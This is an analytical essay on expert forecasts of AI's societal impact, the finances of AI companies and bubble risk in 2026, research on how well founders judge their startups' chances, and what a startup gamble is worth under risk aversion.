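Without a good base rate, the main evidence on whether AI will transform society is what informed people expect. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans.

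In April and May 2026, the panel estimated how likely AI was to reach each level by 2040.

| Level by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | 11% | 8.5% |
| At least level 8 | 70% | 65.5% |

Since electricity is at level 8, the last row shows roughly the chance that AI will be a transformative technology by 2040. Both groups think this is much more likely than not, but they leave about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter no more than credit cards did.

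The forecasts had risen since the panel first answered the question in the summer of 2025. Among people who took part both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by that much.

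In late 2025, critics attacked the wording of another question in the same survey series. It asked which of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030. Even the "slow progress" scenario included large advances. The question also asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, and the institute at first presented those estimates as probabilities.

Neither criticism seems to apply to the Richter scale question, because the scale has levels well below credit cards and panellists estimated the likelihood of each level directly. The scale's weakness is that nobody can measure its levels, so two people who expect the same future could disagree about whether it matters as much as electricity. Part of the rise since 2025 may therefore reflect a change in how people use the scale.

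These forecasts are about society and don't show whether anyone will make money. An expert could give AI a 70% chance of reaching level 8 and decline to buy AI shares without contradicting that forecast.

### The finances of AI companies in late 2026

The companies that build the leading models now have large revenues. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, and had an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes. OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). OpenAI's costs were about $2.09 for each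 dollar of revenue, and Anthropic's were about $1.03.

The two revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. An earlier estimate of OpenAI's annualised revenue also included partner sales in full and came to $70 billion instead of $50 billion, as Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026).

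Growth has also slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, though the latter would still be extraordinary in almost any other industry. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), but the company describes itself as growing rapidly.

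Spending plans depend on the growth continuing. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annual revenue of $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. Even if it could spread the payments evenly over ten years, they would exceed that revenue, at about $90 billion a year.

Whether investors as a group will profit depends on the whole industry's spending. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest about $765 billion in AI in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion in 2031. If the equipment lasts five years and its owners want a return of 10% a year, the 2026 investment has to bring in about $200 billion a year for five years, after running costs such as electricity and staff. If companies kept investing $765 billion a year, they would eventually need about $1 trillion a year after those costs.

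Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualised revenue of about $118 billion. The comparison gives a rough idea of how far revenue still has to grow, though it somewhat overstates the gap because Google, Microsoft and others use much of the equipment for their own products, and buildings last longer than five years. An eightfold rise would not be absurd for an industry in which one company has just grown twelvefold in a year, but it would be very hard to achieve if revenue grew only as fast as OpenAI's reportedly did in October and November.

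Chipmakers are in a much better position for now, because they receive the money that other companies are spending, though dot-com suppliers also did well only for a time. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it. They are most worried about highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data centres. These concerns are sensible, but the parts of the industry depend on one another. If data centres fail to earn enough, their owners will buy fewer chips, and Nvidia's revenue will fall too.

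Share prices were already high by historical standards in July, when an investment bank's note quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026) put large American companies at 41.0 times their average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. The ratio was 32.6 in 1929 and 44.2 in 2000. Earnings were close to trend in both of those years but unusually high this time, so earnings and the price investors pay for each dollar of them could fall together. If earnings fell by a fifth and that price by a third, shares would lose 47%. But two earlier peaks are a small sample, and the ratio covers the whole market, including companies that have little to do with AI.

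Statistical tests for bubbles are more reassuring, but not conclusive. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated a market without a bubble, in which a new technology raised companies' future dividends. The standard test still found a bubble in 93% to 100% of the simulations. They then removed the part of real share prices that productivity, patents and investment in information technology could explain. A bubble remained in the dot-com boom from December 1999 to March 2000, but none remained in the AI boom from 2020 to 2025.

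That method could easily miss a bubble in AI, because it treats heavy investment as a reason for high prices, and sceptics mainly complain that companies are investing too much in data centres. The economists acknowledge that a boom can inflate their measures of technology, and say only that their result limits how large a bubble could be. Their data also end before the latest fall in prices. An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026).

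### What optimists and sceptics are comparing

Optimists and sceptics often choose comparisons that bear on different questions, so both can be right.

| Comparison | Side it favours | Question it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Optimists | Will AI transform society? | People chose it because it succeeded |
| Google and Amazon | Optimists | Will one company profit? | Leaves out companies such as eToys |
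| 42 national stock markets | Optimists | Will investors as a group profit? | Covers whole markets, not new technologies |
| Railways in 1873, the internet in 2000 | Sceptics | Will investors as a group profit? | People chose them because prices crashed |
| Uber | Sceptics | Will one company profit? | A single company in another industry |

*AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, October 2025) describes how technology executives answer warnings about share prices by distinguishing a "good" industrial bubble, which leaves useful things behind, from a "bad" financial one. That is a reasonable answer to someone who doubts that society will benefit, but it doesn't reassure shareholders, who paid for the useful things. Thornhill thinks the AI boom is probably both kinds of bubble.

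*Understanding the LLM Bubble* (American Affairs, February 2026) compares AI companies to Uber and argues that neither ever offered products that people would pay a profitable price for. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter is evidence against such a sweeping claim, although the company returned to a loss in the third. The description still fits OpenAI.

Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether AI investors as a group will profit. Storm, a sceptic, expects the enthusiasm for AI infrastructure to collapse soon. Each side has a reference class that favours it, but both classes have selection problems. The famous crashes that support the sceptics leave out booms that ended well, such as television's. Optimists can point to Goetzmann's markets, but many of those booms had nothing to do with a new technology. Wang and Chen cite a closer match, research showing that sharp price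 rises in single industries make a crash more likely but don't necessarily lower average returns. If AI shares follow that pattern, investors face a higher risk of heavy losses, but they aren't necessarily making a bad bet on average.

Unlike a forecast about the technology, a bet on AI depends on the price paid. Chip shares fell by a quarter in October and November, though AI did not become less capable. Unless the companies' prospects worsened by as much, the same bet now has better odds of paying off than it had in September.

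## How well founders judge their own chances

Investors value a young company partly based on what its founders expect, and the founders commit years of work based on the same expectations. If Saltmere's founders say they have an 80% chance of success, that estimate is useful only if founders who say 80% succeed about that often.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. It can't be measured from one forecast, because companies with a true 80% chance of survival still fail one time in five. Researchers collect many forecasts, group them by stated probability and count how often the event happened in each group. If 100 founders say 80% and 50 of their companies survive, the founders overestimated their chances by 30 percentage points on average.

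Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. If half of all companies survive and every founder says 50%, the founders are perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which companies will last. Hyytinen, Lahtonen and Pajarinen therefore also look at resolution in *Forecasting Errors of New Venture Survival* (2014). Resolution is high when the companies that survived had been given higher probabilities than those that closed.

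The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between forecast and result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. It equals

calibration error − resolution + *p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of all companies that succeed. Calibration error is the average squared gap between what each group of founders said and how often that group succeeded. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and *p*. In these invented examples, 50 of 100 companies survive.

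| What the founders say | Survivors | Calibration error | Resolution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say 80% | 50 of 100 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.34 |
| All say 50% | 50 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half say 90%, half say 50% | 35 of 50, 15 of 50 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Half say 70%, half say 30% | 35 of 50, 15 of 50 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The founders in the third row are too hopeful, but they score as well as those in the second because they know something about which companies will last.

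Real founders are more like those in the first row. Hyytinen and colleagues studied new firms in Finland and Americans who were starting businesses. Both groups were too optimistic on average, and their forecasts did little to predict which businesses would survive. Learning the base rate might correct founders' average forecast, but it would not help them see which of them will succeed.

A founder also gets very little practice at predicting success. A weather forecaster can check a prediction every day, but a founder may start four companies in a career and wait a decade or more for each result. Suppose a founder gives each of four companies a 30% chance and all four fail. That would happen 24% of the time if 30% was right, and 81% of the time if the true chance was 5%. The likelihood ratio is 3.4, so the four failures are modest evidence that the founder was overconfident. Researchers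 therefore pool many founders, which shows how well founders judge their chances as a group but not how well any one founder does.

### What founders expect and what happens

In the spring of 1985, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg asked 2,994 new American business owners for the odds that their business would succeed, and then for the odds of "any business like yours" (*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, 1988). The owners had good reason to think about the answer, since two thirds had invested at least $10,000 and the typical owner worked 60 hours a week or more.

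| Stated odds of success | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| At least 7 in 10 | 81% of owners | 39% of owners |
| 10 in 10 | 33% of owners | 11% of owners |

About 68% of the owners rated their own odds of success above those of similar businesses, and 5% rated them below. Many of the 68% could have been right about their own business. But if these owners were typical of businesses like theirs, the average odds they gave themselves should have been about the same as the average they gave similar businesses.

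Owners with more reason for confidence were hardly more confident than other owners. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, including education, management experience and starting capital. Together, these factors explained about 1% of the variation in the odds owners gave themselves.

The survey did not define success or set a deadline, which is a serious weakness. Cooper and colleagues also compared the answers with survival rates from older studies, not with what later happened to these owners. The typical respondent had already been in business for a year, which improves the odds. About 64% of the American establishments that opened in 2013 and lasted a year reached their fifth year. That is close to the odds the owners gave similar businesses and well below the odds they gave their own. Some owners may not have meant their answers as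 probabilities, since 280 of the 939 who answered both questions and were certain of their own success were equally certain about any business like theirs.

Asking founders to forecast something countable avoids much of this vagueness. Dinlersoz and Ma (2026), in *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation*, linked 17 million American business applications to the applicants' expectations and later outcomes. On average, applicants overestimated how many people they would employ in the first year, mainly because many who expected to hire never did. Those who expected to hire and did usually underestimated how many people they would employ.

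Suppose ten applicants each expect to employ five people. Seven never hire anyone, and the other three hire six each. Together the ten expected 50 jobs and created 18, but the three who hired had all guessed too low. A researcher who surveyed only those three would conclude that founders are too pessimistic. Dinlersoz and Ma also found that applicants with bigger plans were more likely to hire and hired more people, so their forecasts had some predictive value.

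Established owners make similar errors about the near future. In *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022) followed about 1,000 Utah entrepreneurs for 13 months. Owners who received no help overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5 percentage points on average. They were also too sure of their forecasts. Yang and colleagues asked each owner for a range that would contain actual growth 80% of the time, and the ranges were 21 percentage points too narrow.

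These were mostly small firms with two employees and seven years in business, so their owners had received plenty of feedback. Owners of firms at least seven years old still overestimated by a median of 4 points. Yang and colleagues note that managers of large firms do not overestimate on average, though finance chiefs of major corporations give ranges at least as narrow. Utah residents are unusually optimistic in opinion polls, so the error may be smaller elsewhere.

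Bad news from an expert doesn't always change a founder's plans. In 2007, the economist Thomas Åstebro and two colleagues reported on inventors who had paid a Canadian agency to assess their inventions. About a third of those advised to stop kept spending money, and half kept spending time. Inventors who were more optimistic, or who had already spent more, were more likely to continue. The agency's advice was good, as Kahneman shows in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He writes that of 411 inventions with the lowest grade, five reached the market and none succeeded.

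### Studies that find less optimism

Some founders underestimate their firms' prospects. *Learning from Errors in Entrepreneurship* (Hebert, 2021) used a French government survey of more than 200,000 founders, with a response rate of about 90%, and compared their plans to grow and hire with their later tax files. About 21% had been too optimistic and 36% too pessimistic.

That result is hard to compare with the American ones because the question limits the possible errors. Only 24% of the French founders planned to hire. Those who planned to hire nobody could be wrong only by hiring someone, so most of the sample could err only by being too pessimistic. The survey also covers founders of every kind, including many who just wanted to create a job for themselves and may not have had high hopes.

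Hyytinen and his coauthors mention two other dissenting studies. Lowe and Ziedonis could not link overoptimism to attempts to commercialise inventions from American universities, and Hogarth and Karelaia questioned the usual account of how people come to start businesses. The claim that founders are overconfident is therefore too broad. The evidence for it is strongest when they judge their chances of survival, whether a planned business will open and hire, and how precisely they can predict their sales.

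### Why founders expect too much

One explanation is that overly hopeful people are more likely to start businesses. The best evidence comes from a British survey that followed the same people for up to 18 years. Each year, respondents said whether they expected to be better or worse off in a year's time, and a year later they said whether they were. In *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2019) used the errors in these forecasts to measure each person's optimism while everyone in the sample was still an employee, so neither a business nor its investors could have influenced the answers.

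The 618 people who later became self-employed had been more optimistic than those who never did. Once self-employed, those with below-average optimism earned 32% more than those with above-average optimism, after adjustment for past earnings, hours and other differences. Each additional standard deviation of optimism lowered self-employed earnings by an estimated £283 a month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to more than £560. Most of these people ran ordinary small businesses, so the result may not apply to companies like Saltmere.

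Selection can make founders overoptimistic even if people judge their ideas correctly on average. Landier and Thesmar (2006), in *Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs*, consider people who each have an idea worth *V* if it succeeds and a job worth *W*. A person starts the business if they estimate its chance of success at more than *W*/*V*.

Suppose success is worth $1 million and everyone's true chance is 30%, but a third of people think it is 10%, a third 30% and a third 50%. The average estimate is right. If their jobs are worth $200,000, people start businesses only if they think their chance is above 20%, so only the second and third groups do, and their average estimate is 40%. If the jobs are worth $400,000, only the third group does. They overestimate their chance by 20 points, and on average they would have been better off keeping their jobs.

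This account predicts more overoptimism among people with good alternatives and among those whose ideas are hard to judge. Landier and Thesmar found both patterns in French data. Better-educated founders and those who developed their own idea were more overoptimistic, while people who took over an existing business were less so. *Small Business Overconfidence* quotes a comparison between countries in which higher confidence went with lower approximate survival rates. This also fits the account, but it is weak evidence because countries differ in so many other ways.

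Selection doesn't fully excuse founders' overestimates. In the example, a founder who knew how unreliable such estimates are would lower the 50% estimate toward 30%, as Kahneman and Tversky advised the publisher to do with sales forecasts. Selection leads to excess optimism only because founders don't make this correction.

An experiment by the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, published in 1999, suggests why founders don't judge their own chances well. Players decided at the same time whether to enter a market with a small capacity. The best-ranked entrants, up to that capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With a capacity of four, the entrants together broke even if nine players entered and lost money if more did. Players were ranked at random in some rounds and by their scores on puzzles or trivia in others.

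More players entered when skill mattered. The difference was largest among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill would affect their winnings. These volunteers seem to have forgotten that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason. Many players expected the average entrant to lose money but entered anyway. Innovation Growth Lab's database of business trials lists the findings as consistent with the idea that overconfidence causes too many people to start businesses. Saltmere's founders could make the same mistake if they compared themselves with ordinary engineers, because their competitors will also be engineers confident enough to start a company.

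But a founder who is more hopeful than everyone else may still be right. Gans (2026), in *Belief Dispersion and Entrepreneurial Entry*, argues that a venture's value comes from optimism that the founder expects rivals not to share, since rivals who shared it might enter too. Founders of good ventures therefore normally disagree with outsiders, and only the results can show whether founders tend to be right.

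Confidence might also be partly self-fulfilling, since an optimistic founder may work harder or persuade more customers. But the optimists in the British results earned less, which counts against a large benefit. Yang and colleagues think overconfidence does make owners work more, but that they gain little from it. The median owner's answers implied that an extra hour of work was worth $3 more than it cost. After correcting for overoptimism, the economists estimated that the same hour lost $70, though this figure depends heavily on how they valued the owners' time.

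Founders also have a motive to exaggerate when raising money, which probably inflates the forecasts in their pitches but explains little of the research findings. Cooper and colleagues collected forecasts through questionnaires to members of a small-business association, not through pitches to investors, and the Utah results held up when Yang and colleagues accounted for payments for accurate forecasts. However, founders who have to persuade investors may come to believe their own pitches. Dawson and colleagues cite the idea that optimism evolved because people who believe in themselves convince others more easily.

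After making a decision, people may also convince themselves that it was right, which Cooper and colleagues suggested as a reason for new owners' extreme confidence. Dawson and others found that people who became self-employed were already optimistic and then became more so. The tendency of optimists to start businesses and this later increase together seem to explain founders' confidence better than either does alone.

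### What improves founders' judgement

Yang and colleagues showed a randomly chosen group of founders in Utah the errors in their own past forecasts every month, but this did not reduce overconfidence. Owners who weren't shown their errors tended to misremember them, and the median owner recalled an error of zero. Owners who saw their errors could no longer misremember them, but those who had overestimated most tended to blame outside events for the shortfall instead.

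Another group received monthly prompts to write down a theory of why their business was distinctive, derive predictions from it and test them. Owners who put more effort into testing overestimated less. Those who put more effort into the theory gave wider ranges for their sales but overestimated more, perhaps because the exercise encouraged them to dwell on what made their business special. Yang and colleagues measured effort crudely, by the length of the written answers, and they describe the paper as preliminary.

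The French founders in Hebert's study seemed to learn from their mistakes. Those who had expected too much usually lowered their expectations by the next survey, and the same founder made errors less often over time. The analysis required several answers from each founder, so it leaves out those whose companies closed early, who may have learned less or too late.

The largest training trials taught founders to treat a business idea as a scientist treats a hypothesis. In the first, reported in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), 116 Italian startups all received ten sessions on getting feedback from the market. Half of the courses also taught founders to predict how an idea would perform and test the prediction rigorously. For example, Saltmere's founders might predict that 15 of 50 fish farms would pay a deposit, and decide before asking them to drop the product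 if fewer than five did.

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined that trial with three more in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms in total. Founders with the extra training were more likely to abandon their idea. They were also more likely to make one or two radical changes to their product or customers, and less likely to make none or more than two. Their firms performed better on average. Camuffo and colleagues think the training made founders search more efficiently and taught them "methodic doubt", a habit of asking what could make the idea fail.

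Abandoning an idea is good judgement only if the idea was bad, so Novelli, Coali and Gambardella (2022), in *Understanding Probabilistic Reasoning in Innovation*, examine whether trained founders give up on too many good ones. Nobody can observe what an abandoned idea would have earned, so they compared the two groups' funding, revenue growth and survival, and asked professionals to rate the founders' pitches. They call this evidence suggestive. It can't settle the question for venture-backed companies, where one huge success may outweigh hundreds of failures. Even at the 1.9% rate for funded American startups, 759 firms would include only about 14 outlier successes.

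The trials also measured what founders did, which is only indirect evidence about their calibration. A founder could learn to drop weak ideas sooner and still give the remaining idea a 90% chance of success.

Telling people the base rate may not make them more cautious either. Zempléni and Rodríguez (2024), in *Too Much or Too Little Faith in Success?*, offered Colombian founders and would-be founders a choice between a certain 5,000 pesos and a business game that paid 20,000 pesos, about $5.30, if they scored high enough. Entering the game paid more on average than the certain payment only for someone with more than a 25% chance of winning. Before learning the odds, 80.8% of the less prepared half chose to enter.

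Then the researchers told them that about 20% of players would win. At that rate the game was worth 4,000 pesos on average, less than the certain payment, yet entry among the less prepared half rose by 6.8 percentage points. They may have previously thought the game was even harder, or disliked not knowing the odds. When participants then learned how their own preparation compared with other people's, entry in the less prepared half fell by 7.2 points. Neither message had a detectable effect on the better prepared half.

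The rise could be due to chance, since it was significant only at the 10% level, and the fall may partly reflect participants' reaction to a number they had just seen. A game for a few dollars is also a poor substitute for years of work. But the results suggest that a warning such as "90% of startups fail" will do little to change the minds of founders who already expect most others to fail. Information about their own skills and products is more likely to do so.

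Saltmere's founders could get more practice by forecasting smaller events. If they wrote down ten predictions a month, such as whether a farm would renew its order, they would have 120 results after a year. If they gave ten of those predictions a 90% chance and only six came true, that would be a clear warning that they were overconfident. A good record would be weaker evidence that they can judge the company's chances, because someone may predict next month's orders well and still be badly wrong about the next eight years.

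### Founders who gave themselves low odds

Some of the most successful founders say they expected to fail. In a 2001 interview with the Academy of Achievement, Jeff Bezos recalled telling Amazon's first investors that there was a 70% chance they would lose all their money. He reasoned that about 10% of startups succeed and gave himself triple that chance. Elon Musk said at the SXSW festival in 2018 that he had initially given both SpaceX and Tesla less than a 10% chance of succeeding.

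Bezos started from a base rate of 10% and adjusted it to 30%. That requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, roughly the ratio for an earlier exit among the founders in VCBench. An adjustment of that size is reasonable, but that doesn't show that 30% was right.

People ask Bezos and Musk about their early odds because they succeeded, so the success of all three companies is not good evidence that these forecasts were too pessimistic. This is true even though the chance of three successes would be at most 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.3%, if the forecasts were correct and the outcomes independent. Suppose 1,000 founders each give themselves a 30% chance. If they are well calibrated, 300 succeed, and if they are wildly overconfident, perhaps 20 do. In both cases, the founders who later give famous interviews come from the successes and report the same 30% forecast.

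The stories also come from memory, years after the event. The Utah owners misremembered forecasts that were only months old, and a successful founder may enjoy recalling how unlikely success seemed. Bezos's warning to his investors is somewhat better evidence because other people heard it at the time, but a warning to friends and family may be deliberately gloomy.

An accelerator could test founders' estimates fairly by asking every applicant how likely their company is to be sold or go public at more than $500 million within ten years. It would seal the answers and later publish the results for all applicants, including those it rejected. Because such successes are rare, it would need thousands of applicants to distinguish founders with a 2% chance from those with a 4% chance.

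## What a small chance of a large reward is worth to one person

A founder and an investor can agree on a startup's chances and still reasonably make different decisions. Suppose one of Saltmere's founders gives up $50,000 of pay a year for four years, or $200,000, for a 12% chance of $5 million. These figures are realistic, since about 12% of venture-backed founders receive anything at the exit, and the median payment among those who do is $4.8 million. The founder's average payoff from this bet is $600,000, which is $400,000 more than the pay given up.

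An investor who put $200,000 into each of 100 companies at the same odds would spend $20 million and collect $60 million on average. If the companies' results were independent, the investor would lose money only if three or fewer succeeded, a chance of about 1 in 700, while the founder, who has only one company, has an 88% chance of losing.

### Utility and risk aversion

Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. It usually rises more slowly than wealth, because an extra $100,000 makes far more difference to someone with $50,000 than to a millionaire. Economists often write the utility of wealth *W* as

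*W*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or ln *W* when γ = 1.

Here γ is relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly a person discounts gambles whose stakes are a fixed share of their wealth. When their wealth doubles, the value of one more dollar stays the same if γ is 0, halves if γ is 1, and falls to a quarter if γ is 2.

People can roughly estimate their own γ by imagining a coin toss in which heads doubles everything they own. Someone with a γ of 1 would accept the toss if tails cost less than half their wealth. At a γ of 2 the limit is a third, and at 3 it is about a quarter.

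With logarithmic utility (a γ of 1), the founder's decision depends on savings.

| Wealth now | If the company fails (88%) | If it succeeds (12%) | Average change in log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $300,000 | $5.3 million | 0.88 × ln 0.6 + 0.12 × ln 10.6 = −0.17 |
| $2 million | $1.8 million | $6.8 million | 0.88 × ln 0.9 + 0.12 × ln 3.4 = +0.05 |

The person with $500,000 should refuse and the one with $2 million should accept, although the odds and the average gain are the same for both. The certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum a person values as much as the gamble, is a loss of about $77,000 for the first person and a gain of about $111,000 for the second. The gamble becomes worth taking at a wealth of about $900,000, or $2.4 million for someone with a γ of 2.

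A bigger prize does surprisingly little to make the bet worth taking. With logarithmic utility, the person with $500,000 should take it only if the prize is at least about $21 million. With a γ of 2, no prize is big enough, because utility is −1/*W*, where *W* is wealth in millions of dollars, and can never rise above zero. An infinite fortune would raise this person's utility from −2 to 0, while failure would lower it to −3.33. A 12% chance of gaining 2 adds 0.24 to expected utility, and an 88% chance of losing 1.33 subtracts 1.17.

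### What the founder's gamble is worth

Real payoffs are much more uneven than a single prize of $5 million. The average founder in the data of Azevedo and colleagues receives $5.6 million after tax, but the median founder receives nothing. Their figures imply roughly these results for 1,000 founders:

- 880 receive nothing.
- 60 receive up to $4.8 million.
- 48 receive between $4.8 million and $65.6 million.
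- 12 receive more than $65.6 million, and one of them gets more than $661 million.

The ten best-paid founders take 79% of the money. Without them, the average would be about $1.2 million.

The economists then ask how large a yearly pay cut a person would accept to become a founder. Someone indifferent to risk would accept a cut of up to $350,095, the average payoff multiplied by the 6.2% chance of an exit each year. Risk-averse people would accept only a far smaller cut. The table uses assumed savings of $246,000, the median for households like those of potential founders. The three salaries are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for Americans aged 25 to 45 with advanced degrees in computing, engineering or business.

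| Salary in another job, after tax | Largest pay cut, γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $51,000 | $350,095 | $17,911 | $5,351 |
| $115,000 | $350,095 | $28,197 | $10,110 |
| $246,000 | $350,095 | $42,313 | $17,547 |

At the median salary and a γ of 0.9, the founder's shares are worth only 8.1% of their average payoff. If one of Saltmere's founders takes home $75,000 from the company and could take home $115,000 elsewhere, the financial payoff alone does not justify the $40,000 cut.

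The discount is so steep because the shares pay out almost entirely in cases where the founder is already rich. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2008) considers a founder with a γ of 2 who knows that the company will exit next year but not for how much. That founder would value a small extra claim on the proceeds at 9 to 22 cents per dollar of its average payout.

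Such founders would gain by giving up part of the jackpot in exchange for some money if the company fails, and a diversified investor could profit from the trade. Hall and Woodward explain that investors don't offer this because a guaranteed income would give founders less reason to work hard and would attract people who privately doubt their own ideas.

A tax could provide some of this insurance. Azevedo and colleagues simulate one that founders pay as their company's valuation rises and get back in full if it later falls. Many failed founders would receive a refund, so the share who end up with something would rise from 12% to 44%, while the average payoff would fall from $5.6 million to $4.7 million. A founder indifferent to risk would be worse off, but one with a γ of about 1 would prefer the new tax.

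### Why the newer estimates are lower

The published version of the older study, Hall and Woodward (2010), reports an average payoff of $5.8 million (about $9.2 million in 2025 dollars), but the gamble was worth only slightly more than zero to a founder with a γ of 2. Azevedo and colleagues repeated the calculation with their own data and the older study's assumptions. In 2025 dollars, the founder is assumed to start with $1.6 million and take home $176,072 a year from the startup, compared with the $307,320 they could earn elsewhere.

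| γ | Hall and Woodward | New data, companies founded 1987–2008 | New data, companies founded 1987–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9.2 million | $5.5 million | $2.0 million |
| 0.9 | $1.4 million | −$0.4 million | −$0.8 million |
| 2 | $0.3 million | −$1.1 million | −$1.2 million |

The average payoff per year of work falls from about $2.4 million in the older study to $708,258 for companies founded in the same period in the newer records, and to $350,095 for all companies in those records. Later companies paid less, but most of the decline remains when the founding years match. As with the lower success rates, this is probably because the newer records include more failures. Companies founded before 1995 also appear to have been worth far more at exit than later ones of the same age, even those that exited long after the dot-com crash, which fits this explanation.

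The models also differ in the timing of exits, which probably explains some of the gap. Hall and Woodward allowed for the best exits coming early, and companies that exited after only one to two years produced more than a quarter of the total value. Azevedo and colleagues give every company the same chance of an exit each year, so their large payoffs arrive later on average.

### Why founding may be worth more than this

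A founder's salary often rises before the exit, although Azevedo and colleagues assume that it stays low until then. *Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship* (Ewens, Nanda and Stanton, 2020) uses pay surveys of American venture-backed technology companies from 2015 and 2017. Founder-CEOs earned an average of $85,000 a year at companies that were still deciding what to make, and $165,000 at companies that were past that stage but had no revenue yet. Differences in age and funding explain part of the gap, but similar companies still paid about 44% more once they had a product.

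If a founder's pay rises as the company progresses, the period of low pay is shorter and the founder needs less in savings. Ewens and colleagues estimate that someone with a γ of 2 who earns $400,000 should have $1.25 million before founding a company that will always pay them $150,000, but only $660,000 if their pay rises with progress. These estimates use payoffs from companies founded between 1987 and 2006, which the newer records suggest were unusually good, so the savings needed today are probably higher.

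The raise also comes with a greater risk of losing the job, since the yearly chance that investors replace the founder as chief executive rises from about 1% before there is a product to nearly 6% afterwards. Senior employees who join a startup do worse than its founders on both salary and shares. Ewens and colleagues conclude that very few high earners should take such a job for the money.

Founders who fail can also return to ordinary jobs. The Hustle's *According to New Research, You Should Probably Start Your Own Business* reports that, in the survey used in Manso's *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (2016), self-employed people who failed and went back to salaried work had lifetime earnings similar to those of colleagues who never left. Most of these self-employed people had not run venture-backed companies. An early version of the pay study, Ewens and colleagues (2019),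 also found no general pay penalty for returning founders, but mentions this only in a footnote, without showing the analysis.

A job to return to is a form of wealth. At an interest rate of 5%, a secure salary of $75,000 a year is worth $1.5 million, so someone with that prospect and $500,000 in savings is in roughly the same position as the person with $2 million, who should accept the gamble. But they can't spend the future salary while the startup pays little, so they may still run out of money.

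This is less of a reason to raise the estimates than it seems, because both models already assume that a failed founder goes straight back to full pay. But they leave out the founder's freedom to quit. The founder in Azevedo and colleagues' model waits an average of 16 years for an exit, and someone who would give up after three years has much less to lose. By the ninth year, the founder in Hall and Woodward's main example would be better off taking a job.

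Some people also value the work itself. A founder with a γ of 2 and the median salary should accept a pay cut of about $10,000 a year for the chance of a large payout. If they accept a cut of $40,000, they are paying the other $30,000 to run their own company. To check whether it is worth that much to them, they can ask whether they would run the same company for $30,000 less than their old salary if it could never make them rich.

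Others simply like long shots, as lottery players do. This looks much like overconfidence, but people who enjoy long shots can accept that they have a 12% chance and still want to play, while overconfident people would likely say that their own chance is higher.

### Founders who plan to give the money away

A founder who intends to donate the payoff may be right to take more risk than one who intends to keep it. The tenth million adds little to one person's comfort, but it can buy nearly as much medicine for strangers as the first million did, because one donor's gifts are usually small compared with total spending on a large cause.

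Suppose the founder will donate the money either way, to a cause that has a budget of $200 million and whose usefulness grows with the logarithm of that budget. A 12% chance of $5 million is then worth about $393,000 more to the cause than the $200,000 of pay, almost the full average gain of $400,000. A donor in this position should decide much as the investor with 100 companies does.

The argument is weaker for a small cause. If a charity has $500,000 and the founder is its only donor, the arithmetic is the same as for the person with $500,000, and the founder should refuse.

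It is also weaker when donors make the same bet. If 100 donors to the larger cause all founded companies in one industry, and those companies succeeded or failed together, the average gain would be $40 million, but the gamble would be worth only about $11 million to the cause. Together the donors would be putting a tenth of the budget at risk, though each might reasonably feel too small to matter.

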